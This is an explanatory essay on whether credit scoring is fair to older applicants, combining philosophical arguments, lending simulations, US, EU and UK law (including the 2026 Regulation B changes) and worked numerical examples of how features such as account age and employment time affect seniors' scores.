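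Some philosophers doubt that calibration is necessary for fairness. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not think a lack of calibration is unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and sees little reason to judge algorithms differently. This argument weakens the claim that calibration is all that matters. It is a weaker defense of a lender that knowingly uses scores that are too low for older applicants, since the lender could correct them.

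### Equal chances for people who would repay

The argument for equal opportunity is that lenders refuse applicants to avoid defaults, so they have no good reason to refuse someone who would repay. If two people would both repay, neither should face a greater risk of refusal because of their age group. The true positive rate should therefore be the same for seniors and younger applicants. Applying the same reasoning to defaulters as well leads to equalized odds.

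Kleinberg and colleagues describe the underlying idea as treating people comparably when their future behaviour is comparable. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend separation for credit scoring because it accounts for the different costs of refusing someone who would repay and approving someone who would default.

However, unequal error rates need a further argument before they count as discrimination. Loi and Heitz (2022) write in *Is calibration a fairness requirement* that the best-known critics of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, reported unequal error rates for Black and white defendants without clearly explaining why these were discriminatory.

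The main difficulty with the argument is that nobody knows at the time of application who will repay. Two seniors with a 0.7 chance of repaying may look identical to the lender, and one may later fall ill and default. Using this score, the lender can approve more seniors who will repay only by also approving more who will default.

At the cut-off of 0.80, the lender in the example could achieve equal opportunity in two ways. It could approve every senior, including those with a 30% risk of default. Or it could keep its cut-off for seniors and refuse about 93% of the younger applicants with a 0.85 chance of repaying. Both options satisfy the criterion equally well, even though the second helps no senior and harms many younger people.

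*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that formal fairness criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect. In its example of college admissions, several popular criteria lead to a class that is less diverse and less academically prepared than one the college could have admitted. Under one criterion, the college must admit every applicant with the same probability.

The gap between 56% and 100% still matters despite these problems. Creditworthy seniors bear most of the harm from what the lender doesn't know. If the lender could cheaply find out more about the seniors with a 0.7 chance, such as how much they have saved, it could separate some of the repayers from the defaulters and lend to more of the repayers without lowering its standard for anyone. Equal opportunity is thus more convincing as a reason to improve predictions than as a rule to enforce exactly.

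Both arguments so far concern fairness at a single decision. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) contrasts this with fair chances over a lifetime. For age, a lifetime view can lead to a very different conclusion.

### Everyone passes through every age

People do not usually change race or sex, but everyone who lives long enough is young and later old. This suggests an argument that a stricter rule for seniors is less serious than a stricter rule for one race or sex:

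1. Justice concerns how people's whole lives compare, so an inequality at one moment matters only if it makes someone's life as a whole worse than another's.
2. Everyone with a normal lifespan belongs to each age group in turn.
3. A stable rule that favours younger borrowers therefore helps and later restricts the same people.
4. Such a rule need not make anyone's whole life worse than anyone else's.

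Gosseries calls this *complete-life neutrality*. It works fairly well for a minimum voting age, because today's adults couldn't vote as teenagers either.

In lending, the third premise is the weakest. Gosseries points out that age rules and the conditions around them change, so they often treat generations differently. A person who was 75 in 2026 was 30 in 1981 and applied for early loans under different lending practices. If today's models favour 30-year-olds, that person is disadvantaged now but never had the benefit at 30.

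Lifespans also differ, which affects how long people have to recover from being refused credit. A 22-year-old whom lenders treat harshly will grow out of the disadvantaged group, but a 75-year-old will not. *Longevity and Age-Group Justice* (2023) argues that age, unlike sex or nationality, cannot be discussed without assumptions about how long people live. Gosseries doubts that exclusion from age 60 until death is much less serious than a lifelong partial exclusion.

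Even a rule that never changes needs a reason in its favor. Gosseries imagines a society in which women hold all political power and men do all paid work one year, and they swap roles the next. Men and women may be equal over their whole lives, but the arrangement still restricts everyone's freedom without a good reason. Similarly, a lender cannot justify refusing seniors now just by showing that they once benefited from the rule.

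One possible argument for limits on older people is that they can share scarce resources more equally over whole lives. Gosseries mentions compulsory retirement, which may free jobs for people who have had fewer opportunities. The argument applies only weakly to lending, because refusing a creditworthy older applicant does not normally give a younger person a loan. It could do so only if the lender did not have enough money to lend to both.

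Other objections reject the first premise. Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*, discusses a society where all lives are equally good overall, but at any moment the young flourish and the old are miserable. This seems unjust, though less so than racial or gender discrimination. Juliana Bidadanure concludes that age groups must also be equals at every moment, without one dominating or stigmatising another. *The Unequal Right to Age Equality* similarly calls for equal concern for each person at any given time, and for individual assessment. Wagland objects in *Social injustice* that a whole-life view would condone discrimination against older people.

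A moderate position is to judge fairness over whole lives but also insist that people can meet their basic needs at every age. Gosseries suggests that this would justify closer scrutiny of age rules in housing and health care. Refusing a senior a loan to repair a leaking roof would then need a stronger defence than refusing a loan for a holiday. The whole-life argument may explain why some age differences seem less offensive than racial ones, but it provides little support for refusing creditworthy seniors.

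### Harm to borrowers and the delayed effects of lending

Some people defend refusals as a protection for the applicant. They argue that defaulting leaves a person worse off than being refused, and that below some chance of repaying, the expected harm of a loan exceeds its expected benefit. On this view, a lender should not make loans that are likely to harm the borrower, so approving more seniors with low scores could hurt the people it was meant to help.

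Studies of delayed effects make this argument more precise by following what happens to borrowers' credit scores. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use a simple model adapted from earlier work. Repaying a loan raises a person's score, and defaulting lowers it. In one version, the changes are +75 and −150 points. An approved applicant with a chance *p* of repaying then has an expected change of

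75 × *p* − 150 × (1 − *p*)

The borrower's expected gain is positive if *p*, the chance of repayment, is above two-thirds. A lender that counts a default as four times as costly as refusing someone who would have repaid approves only applicants whose chance is above 80%. Applicants between 67% and 80% would gain on average from a loan, but the lender would refuse them. Refusing a senior with a 70% chance protects the lender but denies the senior an expected gain of 7.5 points.

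The earlier study, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), similarly found that the policy that most improved a disadvantaged group's average score made more loans to the group than the bank's most profitable policy, but did not lend to people who were unlikely to benefit. The model assumed that a refusal had no average effect on an applicant's score, so wrongful refusals appeared only as a growing gap between groups. It may therefore understate their harm to individuals.

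Results can vary with the assumptions used. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated lending with US credit data divided by race. Requiring equal opportunity improved both groups' positions over time. Requiring equal approval rates harmed the advantaged group at first but eventually left both groups better off.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested whether a fairer policy could also become better for the lender. Approving people just below the cut-off causes the lender only a small loss, and those who repay may return as safer customers. In a simulation of 500,000 applicants based on US credit scores, default lowered a score by 150 points and refusal lowered it by 50, while repayment raised it by 37.5, 75 or 150, depending on the scenario. In all three scenarios, a lender that gave fairness little or no weight could have used a fairer policy to reduce either its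 later losses or the worst-off group's refusal rate without worsening the other.

The smallest weight on fairness that avoided this problem lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 620, 580 or 550, depending on how much repayment raised scores. The cut-off for white applicants did not change.

These results come from defining fairness as minimising the refusal rate of the worst-off group. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead tried to equalise refusal rates, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness grew. Under that definition, the lender's later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. This supports expanding access for a disadvantaged group more than it supports closing a gap by refusing others.

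The simulations also show that it is dangerous to judge a policy by its later accuracy, because a policy can become more accurate by harming borrowers. When a lender approves people who then default, their scores fall, so the lender can more easily identify them as risky and refuse them next time. The same policy does not look better if the lender counts only profits and losses on the loans it makes.

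These findings are hard to apply to seniors. The long-term benefits depend on people returning for further loans, and an 80-year-old may not need many more. A default may also be worse for a retired person, who has less chance to recover through future wages. But a loan that keeps a home habitable can be valuable even if the borrower never uses a higher credit score. The simulations that divided borrowers into groups used race, and they measured credit scores, not welfare.

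A stronger objection to the harm argument is that it is paternalistic. *In Defence of Age-Differentiated Paternalism* (Aarhus University, 2023) discusses the common intuition that paternalism is less problematic towards children than towards the elderly, and considers people's competence, how voluntary their choices are and how much good an intervention does. A senior who understands a loan and chooses it freely has as strong a claim to take the risk as a 40-year-old. To justify a stricter cut-off for seniors, a lender would need evidence that default harms them more, and would still have to explain why it should make the choice for them.

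### When the score is wrong and when it is right

The arguments' conclusions depend on whether a low score misstates seniors' risk or reflects a real difference. Suppose seniors with a predicted 70% chance of repaying actually repay 85% of the time. Under the argument from accurate risk, the lender must correct the score. The argument for equal chances leads to the same conclusion, because the error makes the lender refuse people who would repay. The harm argument gives no reason to keep the error, since these seniors are safer than the lender thinks. The whole-life argument could at most make the error seem less serious.

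Coots and colleagues found this kind of error for other groups in a study of 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for men, which suggests that women paid too much for their risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for other racial groups, which suggests that their interest rates were too low for their risk.

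The platform did not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a model from the same features, without race or gender. It slightly overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender corrected both errors. They estimated that using the corrected scores would raise women's approval rate by about 1.5 percentage points, lower men's by 0.5 and lower Black applicants' by about 3. Whether a lender may legally use race and gender is a separate question.

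Correcting scores can hurt a disadvantaged group as well as help it. Albanesi and Vamossy's results suggest that conventional US credit scores may already favour older people. If a lender found that its own model underestimated seniors' risk of default, it would have to lower their scores under the argument from accurate risk.

The choice is harder if the score is accurate. If 80% of seniors and 90% of younger applicants repay, recalibration will not remove the gap. A single cut-off is then defensible as long as the lender has made a serious effort to distinguish safe seniors from risky ones. Lowering the cut-off for seniors would give loans to more seniors who would repay, and those with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying might benefit on average. But the lender, other borrowers or a public guarantee would have to cover the extra defaults, and a more accurate score for seniors as a group would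 not settle how to share that cost.

An age gap in predicted repayment can be partly error and partly a real difference. Suppose 90% of younger applicants and 80% of seniors repay, but the model predicts 90% and 70%. Ten points of the 20-point gap in predictions are error, and the other ten reflect a real difference in repayment. The lender should correct the error whichever fairness criterion it prefers, and it needs to choose between criteria only to decide how to handle the real difference.

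## What the law allows lenders to do with age

In the United States, a lender may include age in a credit score but may not count it against anyone aged 62 or over. The rule comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to forbid discrimination by sex or marital status and extended in 1976 to cover age, race and several other characteristics. Regulation B sets out the detailed requirements for applying the Act. Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom has a comparable age threshold for lending.

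### Points for age

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender with a statistically sound scoring system may use age to predict repayment, but may not give a senior's age "a negative factor or value". The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B until 2011, gave an example when it proposed the rule in July 1976. In the example, published in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976), a lender gives its highest score for age to applicants aged 55 to 60, so it must give a 65-year-old at least as many points for age.

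The definition now in force adds a second condition. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), a value is also negative if it is less favourable to seniors than the lender's own experience warrants. The minimum is therefore the higher of two numbers. In this invented scorecard, applicants aged 55 to 60 get 20 points for age, more than any other group under 62:

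| Points for seniors that the lender's data support | Points for ages 55 to 60 | Fewest points the lender may give seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 26 | 20 | 26 |

In the first row, seniors are somewhat riskier than people in their late fifties, but the law requires the lender to score their age as if they were not. In the second row, the lender's records show that seniors are less risky than the best younger band, so the lender must score their age higher than that band's.

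The protection begins at 62. If its data supported this, the lender could give a 61-year-old 12 points for age, but it would have to give the same applicant at least 20 at 62. The rule also covers only the points for age, so a 65-year-old who gets the full 20 can still lose 30 for a low income or a recent change of address.

This wording suits a scorecard that adds up points, but a boosted-tree model or neural network has no separate points for age. One reasonable test is to replace each senior's age in the data with every age under 62, keeping the other features fixed. If the score ever rises, the model treats being older as a disadvantage for that person. Regulation B does not prescribe this test, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 25-year-old with a 40-year credit history.

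A lender may buy a scoring system or build one from several lenders' pooled data, but it must validate the system on its own loans once it has enough of them. If the system fails, it no longer counts as statistically sound for that lender, and the lender must stop using age as a variable.

### Separate scorecards

Some lenders use different scorecards for different ages. The CFPB's official commentary treats two designs differently:

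- One card covers applicants in their twenties or younger, and another covers everyone else. The second card includes seniors in a wide age range, so the lender is not considered to be scoring age.
- Several cards cover narrower ranges, and one of them includes seniors. This system does score age, so the lender must make sure that it does not treat the age of seniors as a class negatively.

This distinction can discourage a lender from building a better model for seniors. A scorecard for everyone over 30 does not trigger the age rule, even though its features may predict well for 40-year-olds and poorly for 75-year-olds. A separate scorecard for seniors might identify more of those who would repay, but the lender would have to show that it complied with the rule.

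### Loan officers and other judgmental systems

Under Regulation B, any system that does not qualify as statistically sound is *judgmental*. Examples include a loan officer's case-by-case decision and a scoring model that fails validation. A judgmental system may not use age directly, even for younger applicants, so a lender using one cannot refuse someone because they are 60.

The rule is looser in another respect, because a lender may use age to interpret other facts about an individual, even when this counts against a senior. The lender may ask how soon an applicant will retire and whether their retirement income will cover the payments. If the loan would outlast the applicant's life expectancy, the lender may ask whether the home would cover the debt and the cost of selling it. The CFPB gives the example of an older applicant who might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with 5% down but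 might with a larger down payment or a shorter term.

Some refusals of older mortgage applicants for insufficient collateral could therefore be lawful, provided the lender assessed each case individually. A policy of demanding more collateral from everyone over 70 would not meet that condition.

Many lenders combine a score with a loan officer's review. In these cases, the score may include age, but the officer may use age only to assess another relevant fact.

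### Permission to favour seniors

Lenders may favour applicants aged 62 or over in any credit system, statistical or judgmental. A lender that finds a gap against seniors may therefore add points to their scores, lower their cut-off or offer them better terms. But a lender that finds a gap against younger applicants may not close it by treating seniors worse, for example by giving them a stricter cut-off.

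Favouring people under 62 because of their age is harder. A lender that wants to offer better terms from age 55, for example, needs a *special purpose credit program*, an exception for groups that would otherwise lack credit. Since July 2026, a for-profit lender running such a program has had to provide evidence for each borrower that, without the program, their age would keep them from getting the credit.

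Reverse mortgage lenders objected to this requirement. A reverse mortgage pays a homeowner, who usually repays nothing until they die, move out or sell. HousingWire's *NRMLA opposes CFPB lending rule changes* describes a letter from the lenders' trade association, which argued that some older people technically qualify for ordinary mortgages but lack the cash for monthly payments. The association also asked the CFPB to confirm that products favouring older borrowers were already lawful. Regulation B does allow reverse mortgages limited to people aged 62 or over, so the objection matters mainly for products open to younger borrowers.

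### A model without age

This rule is hardest to apply when a model leaves out age but uses other features that lower seniors' scores. If this is how the invented lender's model scores seniors too low for their actual risk, has the lender given their age a negative value?

The definition gives some support for answering yes. It covers the use of any "factor, value, or weight" that is less favourable to seniors than the lender's experience warrants, and the factor need not be age itself. The lender's records show that these seniors are less likely to default than their scores suggest.

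The stronger argument is probably that the rule does not cover a model that leaves out age. The definition applies only in relation to the age of older applicants, and the rule concerns the value a lender gives to that age. A model that does not use age gives it no value. The commentary on scorecards supports this reading, because a single card for a wide age range does not count as scoring age even if its features suit seniors badly. The answer might change if a feature were effectively a measure of age, such as a flag for being over retirement age.

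Another provision, which may be more useful to older applicants, bars lenders from discounting or excluding income because it comes from a pension or another retirement benefit. A lender may consider the amount of the income and how likely it is to continue, but must look at the applicant's actual circumstances, not group statistics. The CFPB applies this rule to scoring systems as well as judgmental ones. If a model counts a dollar of pension income for less than a dollar of wages because pensioners in the data defaulted more often, the lender probably breaks the rule, whether or not the model uses age. The provision does not help applicants whose low scores come from other features, such as short credit histories or few open accounts.

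Until 2026, Regulation B offered a broader way to challenge such features, the *effects test*, also known as *disparate impact*. The Federal Reserve took it from employment law. In the version the CFPB later used, the test had three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a neutral practice has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
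3. The practice may still be unlawful if a less harmful one would meet that need as well.

The invented lender would find the third step difficult. At a cut-off of 0.5, adding 0.88 to every senior's score would raise the share of senior repayers it approves from 44% to 77% without worsening the overall ranking. Because Regulation B lets lenders favour seniors, this alternative would also be lawful.

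### The 2026 rule

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, removed the effects test from Regulation B. The rule took effect on 21 July, and the regulation now provides that the Act does not include the test. A neutral criterion is unlawful under the Act only if it serves as a proxy that the lender designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic.

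The CFPB argues, mainly from the wording of ECOA, that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. ECOA forbids a lender to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" age and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of actions, for example by banning conduct that would "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, but ECOA has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve had relied only on congressional reports to support these claims under ECOA, and the CFPB considers such reports insufficient when the text suggests otherwise.

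A 2005 case about age discrimination at work, *Smith v. City of Jackson*, supports this argument. A plurality of the justices found that one clause of the law in that case allowed disparate-impact claims because it referred to actions that adversely affect workers. They read the neighbouring clause, a plain ban on discriminating because of age, as not allowing such claims. ECOA's ban resembles this second clause.

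Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, and opponents made several arguments from the statute's text. They noted that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" in its first disparate-impact case, shortly before Congress wrote ECOA. They also argued that courts must consider how far a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that this could refer to degrees of intent, such as acting on purpose or recklessly.

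Opponents also pointed to the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the Act's section on mortgage lending, although that section does not mention effects either. The CFPB answered that the section includes an exemption for appraisers that makes sense only if such claims exist, while ECOA has no similar exemption. But it acknowledged that Congress added this exemption well after the original section, which makes it weaker evidence of what the original wording meant.

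Some arguments for the rule are less convincing for age than for race or sex. Congress added age to the ban on discrimination in 1976, and according to the Senate report on that law, courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. This weakens, for age, supporters' objection that the congressional reports appeared two years after the original ban. The CFPB also worries that the effects test would push lenders to consider protected characteristics, which could be unconstitutional for race, national origin or sex. But the law already lets lenders consider age in favour of applicants aged 62 and over.

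Opponents also argued that the effects test is especially important for automated models, because intent is hard to prove with them. The CFPB replied that the test could burden developers and users of AI and make it harder to expand credit. Both points may be correct, but the new rule would leave seniors at the invented lender without a claim, however large the gap, because nobody there intended to refuse them.

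Intent is harder to judge when a lender discovers the gap and keeps the model anyway. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has distinguished between acting *because of* a harmful effect and acting *in spite of* it. If courts applied that distinction here, knowing about the gap would not be enough to prove intent, but it could be evidence alongside emails or design documents.

### Who can still bring a challenge

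Several groups have asked courts to overturn the CFPB's revised Regulation B. The first suit was filed on 27 May 2026 in federal court in Washington, DC, according to the National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Rollback* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) names the plaintiffs as two non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. They must first show that the rule harms them enough to give them the right to sue, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) considers proving actual injury the most likely obstacle. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that the rule will harm it because lenders will stop working with it to reduce disparate-impact risk.

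The second suit began on 29 October 2026 in federal court in Massachusetts. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They challenge the rule's end to the effects test, its limits on special purpose credit programs and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. Both suits appear to be pending, and the rule remains in force.

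Even if the rule survives, courts will decide for themselves what the Act means. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis, and one of those judgments was later vacated on other grounds. Two more courts have assumed without deciding that the claims exist. An older applicant who is refused credit could still sue on this basis, but the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes down the rule.

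The Fair Housing Act offers seniors little help. Commenters on both sides noted that lenders would still face disparate-impact claims under it, but its mortgage lending section covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, not age.

Car loans may be different because the Federal Reserve still writes the rules for many car dealers. The 2026 rule did not amend the Fed's version of Regulation B, which still has a footnote on the effects test.

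State law is a more promising route. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, issued joint guidance. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, maintains that disparate-impact claims remain lawful and enforceable, and that federal agencies cannot rewrite state laws. It mentions age and access to loans. But the guidance creates no new rights, so a senior would need a state law that covers age in lending and allows claims based on effects.

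Regulation B lets states protect applicants more strongly than federal law does, but it overrides state laws that would stop lenders from considering age in a sound scoring system or from favouring seniors. A claim under state law against a model that leaves out age would not obviously conflict with either permission.

The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, which it considers unlawful because the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026). That objection has less force for seniors, since federal law allows lenders to consider their age to help them.

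### What a refused American applicant learns

A US lender must tell a consumer about a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either give specific reasons or explain that the applicant can request them within 60 days. The Federal Reserve Board's text requires the principal reasons, such as a short credit history or high debts. Writing only that the applicant missed the required score or did not meet internal standards is not enough. Lenders that received 150 applications or fewer in the previous year may give this information orally.

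If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to know which bureau supplied it, see the score the lender used, get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. Under Regulation B, a lender that considers credit history must look at any information the applicant offers to show that the history is misleading. A retired person could, for example, provide records of a mortgage paid off long ago. The lender can still refuse the loan after considering them.

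These rights help applicants correct mistakes in their own files, but they do not reveal an age gap. An applicant whose notice cites a short credit history cannot tell whether that feature unfairly lowers older people's scores in general. The lender can check this much more easily because it may ask applicants their age, although Regulation B normally forbids it to ask applicants for other kinds of credit about their race or sex.

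### The European Union

The EU regulates credit scoring through several overlapping laws. The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Lenders must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. It is less clear whether a simple logistic regression counts as AI under the Act.

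The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Lenders can find the date that binds them in the consolidated text of the Act.

The AI Act requires a search for bias, but it sets no acceptable age gap and leaves the definition of unlawful discrimination to other laws. The EU's general directive against age discrimination covers employment, not lending. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive forbids discriminatory credit conditions on any ground listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age. National rules implementing it apply from 20 November 2026. The directive still allows lenders to set different conditions if objective criteria justify them. A lender could argue that accurate evidence of risk is such a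 criterion, but would find it harder to justify a model that gives seniors lower scores than their repayment records support.

Under the same directive, a lender must promptly tell a refused applicant about the refusal and any automated processing behind it. The applicant can then ask for a person to explain the assessment and its logic, hear the applicant's point of view and review the decision. The directive does not cover most loans above €100,000 or loans secured on a home. A separate directive on mortgages requires lenders to tell applicants about a refusal and, where relevant, that they based it on automated processing.

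The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data affected the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. The GDPR does not give age the special protection it gives health and ethnicity, so lenders face fewer obstacles when they test their scores by age.

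Older applicants who are refused credit can demand more explanation and a human review in the EU, but the United States has a clearer rule against taking points off for age.

### The United Kingdom

The law in Great Britain is more permissive than US law. The Equality Act 2010 generally forbids age discrimination in services to adults, but a 2012 order made an exception for financial services, including credit. A lender that considers age when assessing risk must use relevant information from a source it can reasonably rely on. It may then treat a 70-year-old less favourably than a 40-year-old, which a US scoring system could not do.

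Lenders appear to have even more freedom if their model leaves out age. The exception in the Equality Act covers anything done in connection with a financial service, and the condition about reliable information applies only to the extent that the lender considers age. An older applicant would therefore struggle to challenge such a model under the Act, even if they could show that its scores were too low for people over 62.

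Financial regulation partly fills this gap. Under the Consumer Duty, the Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others. This gives the regulator a reason to ask about differences by age, but it does not require lenders to give older applicants equal scores or approval rates.

UK lenders have no general duty to give specific reasons for a refusal, so refused applicants there often learn less than those in the United States. If the refusal relied on information from a credit reference agency, the lender must say so and name the agency, so that the applicant can check the file and correct errors. For significant decisions made solely by automated means, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires lenders to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Applicants can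 also complain to the lender and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair in each case.

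## Changing the features

A model that leaves out age can still lower older applicants' scores if its other features have different values or a different meaning for them. A lender that finds a gap can delete such a feature, hold it constant, add a missing one or estimate the weights differently, but some of these changes can widen the gap.

### Features that could lower seniors' scores

| Feature | How it could lower a senior's score | Evidence |
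|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | A retired person has a zero, which for younger people usually means unemployment | Plausible |
| Type of income | A model that learns mainly from wage earners may misjudge pensions | Plausible |
| Loan term | A shorter loan has higher monthly payments relative to income | Plausible |
| Total credit on open accounts | People who have paid off a mortgage have less open credit | Documented effect on seniors' scores, but the mortgage explanation is only plausible |
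| No recent card account | The model has no recent record of how the person uses credit | Documented penalty, but not a lower average for seniors |
| Few accounts or a short history | The score is less accurate | Documented for people with such records, not for seniors as a group |

Time in a job and loan length are ordinary inputs, and both are in the German credit data. Loan length can have a large effect on monthly payments. A $20,000 loan at 8% interest costs about $243 a month over ten years and $406 over five. For someone with a monthly income of $2,000, choosing the shorter loan raises the payments from 12% of income to 20%.

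Economists at the Federal Reserve built a scoring model from US credit records and then removed one feature at a time. Among people with more than two accounts and no serious default on file, removing the total credit limit on open accounts raised the scores of people aged 62 and over by 1.6 percentile points relative to people under 30. The feature had lowered older people's relative scores, probably because the model gave noticeably more points for totals above $92,500, which usually include a mortgage.

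The same model penalised people with no card or similar account reported in the past year about as much as people using two-thirds of their credit limit. Yet removing the share of the limit used from the model slightly lowered seniors' relative scores, probably because many seniors have cards and owe little on them. A feature can therefore help seniors on average and still cause some of them to be refused a loan.

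Newer kinds of data could have similar effects. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), a law article, draws on research in which users of free and older email services defaulted most often. If seniors keep old email addresses for longer, a model that uses the applicant's email service could lower their scores, but this too is only plausible.

A feature can also help predict which group an applicant belongs to without making anyone's score wrong. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) found that the two most influential predictors of default in its data, the credit limit and the latest bill, also helped predict gender. A lender would still have to compare the scores with actual repayment to show harm.

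### How leaving out age weakened a feature

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) found that some features of US credit records partly stand in for age, which slightly lowers older people's scores. Federal Reserve economists examined the cause in detail in a follow-up study.

The study used TransUnion credit bureau records for a random sample of Americans in June 2003 and December 2004, with dates of birth mainly from the Social Security Administration. The main analysis covered the 232,467 people who had two commercial credit scores. The model predicted whether a person would fall at least 90 days behind on any account in the 18 months between those two dates.

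The economists compared models in three steps:

1. They built a baseline model without age. A computer procedure chose from 312 features and fitted separate logistic regressions for people with few accounts, people with past defaults and everyone else.
2. They estimated the weights again in three ways that removed the influence of age differences. One used the whole sample, one only people aged 32 to 61, and one only people aged 40 and over. Each version included separate indicators for age, mostly one for every year.
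3. They scored everyone with the new weights as if they were all the same age, and converted the results to percentiles.

| Age | Average baseline score | Change, whole sample | Change, ages 32–61 | Change, ages 40 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 32.4 | −0.34 | −0.39 | −0.45 |
| 30–39 | 40.3 | −0.30 | −0.32 | −0.80 |
| 40–49 | 47.9 | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.82 |
| 50–61 | 55.5 | +0.30 | +0.61 | −0.47 |
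| 62 and over | 67.7 | +1.28 | +1.21 | +1.39 |

Older people's scores rose and younger people's fell in all three versions. The same exercise for race and sex hardly changed any group's scores.

The cause was the weight on average account age in the model for people with several accounts and no serious default. The typical person under 30 had accounts averaging 16 to 33 months old, while the typical senior's averaged 110 to 152 months. In the baseline model, the coefficients for these two ranges differed by 0.72, so the longer history multiplied the odds of good repayment by about 2.1. In the age-neutral models, the difference was about 0.97, which multiplied the odds by 2.6. The baseline model therefore gave too little weight to a long history, which seniors are more likely to have.

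When the economists reran the procedure that selects the features, seniors' scores rose by 1.7 to 1.9 points. The results for people under 30 ranged from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 0.15, so the loss for them is less certain than the gain for seniors.

### A regression with 400 borrowers

Leaving out age weakened this feature, even though older people have older accounts and default less. Account age might have been expected to partly stand in for age and look more important. The example below shows how it can look less important instead. Each row has 100 invented borrowers.

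| Age | Average account age | Share who repay | Predicted without age | Predicted with age | Estimated with age, everyone scored at one age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 years | 84% | 84% | 84% | 82.5% |
| 30 | 8 years | 90% | 88.5% | 90% | 88.5% |
| 70 | 8 years | 87% | 88.5% | 87% | 88.5% |
| 70 | 14 years | 93% | 93% | 93% | 94.5% |

Among people of the same age, each extra year of account age adds one percentage point to the repayment rate. But 70-year-olds repay three points less often than 30-year-olds whose accounts are equally old. A linear regression without age combines these two effects, because people with older accounts are more often 70:

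weight without age = weight with age + (effect of being 70 × rise in the share aged 70 per year of account age)

The share aged 70 rises by 1/12 per year of account age, so the weight on account age is 1 + (−3 × 1/12), or 0.75. Including age in the model when estimating the weight restores it to 1. If the lender then scores everyone as if they were the same age, halfway between the two groups, the average prediction rises from 90.75% to 91.5% for the 70-year-olds and falls from 86.25% to 85.5% for the 30-year-olds, the same pattern as in the Federal Reserve data.

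The example also shows why the finding is weak evidence of wrongful refusals. The economists conclude that older people's baseline scores are too low, but their comparison is with scores from a model that isolates the effect of account age. In the example, 90% of the 70-year-olds repay. The model without age predicts 90.75%, which is already slightly too high, and the age-neutral prediction is higher still. The real model has many more features and is not linear, so it may not overestimate repayment by actual seniors.

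The economists recommended leaving the feature alone because the effect was small and seniors generally had very high scores. They cautioned that they had built their own model from a smaller sample than commercial developers use, and might have missed effects on small groups. The model did resemble commercial ones. On one commercial score, the Federal Reserve reported averages of 34.3 for people under 30 and 68.1 for people aged 62 and over, close to the baseline averages. But the data are more than 20 years old, and they cover only credit bureau records, so the study could not test features such as time in a job.

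### Comparing four changes

A second invented example concerns time in a job. In it, 95 of 100 workers repay, as do 85 of 100 unemployed people under 62 and 95 of 100 retired seniors. A model that uses only whether someone has a job predicts a repayment rate of 95% for the workers and 90% for everyone else. It underrates the retired seniors by five percentage points because it groups them with the unemployed people.

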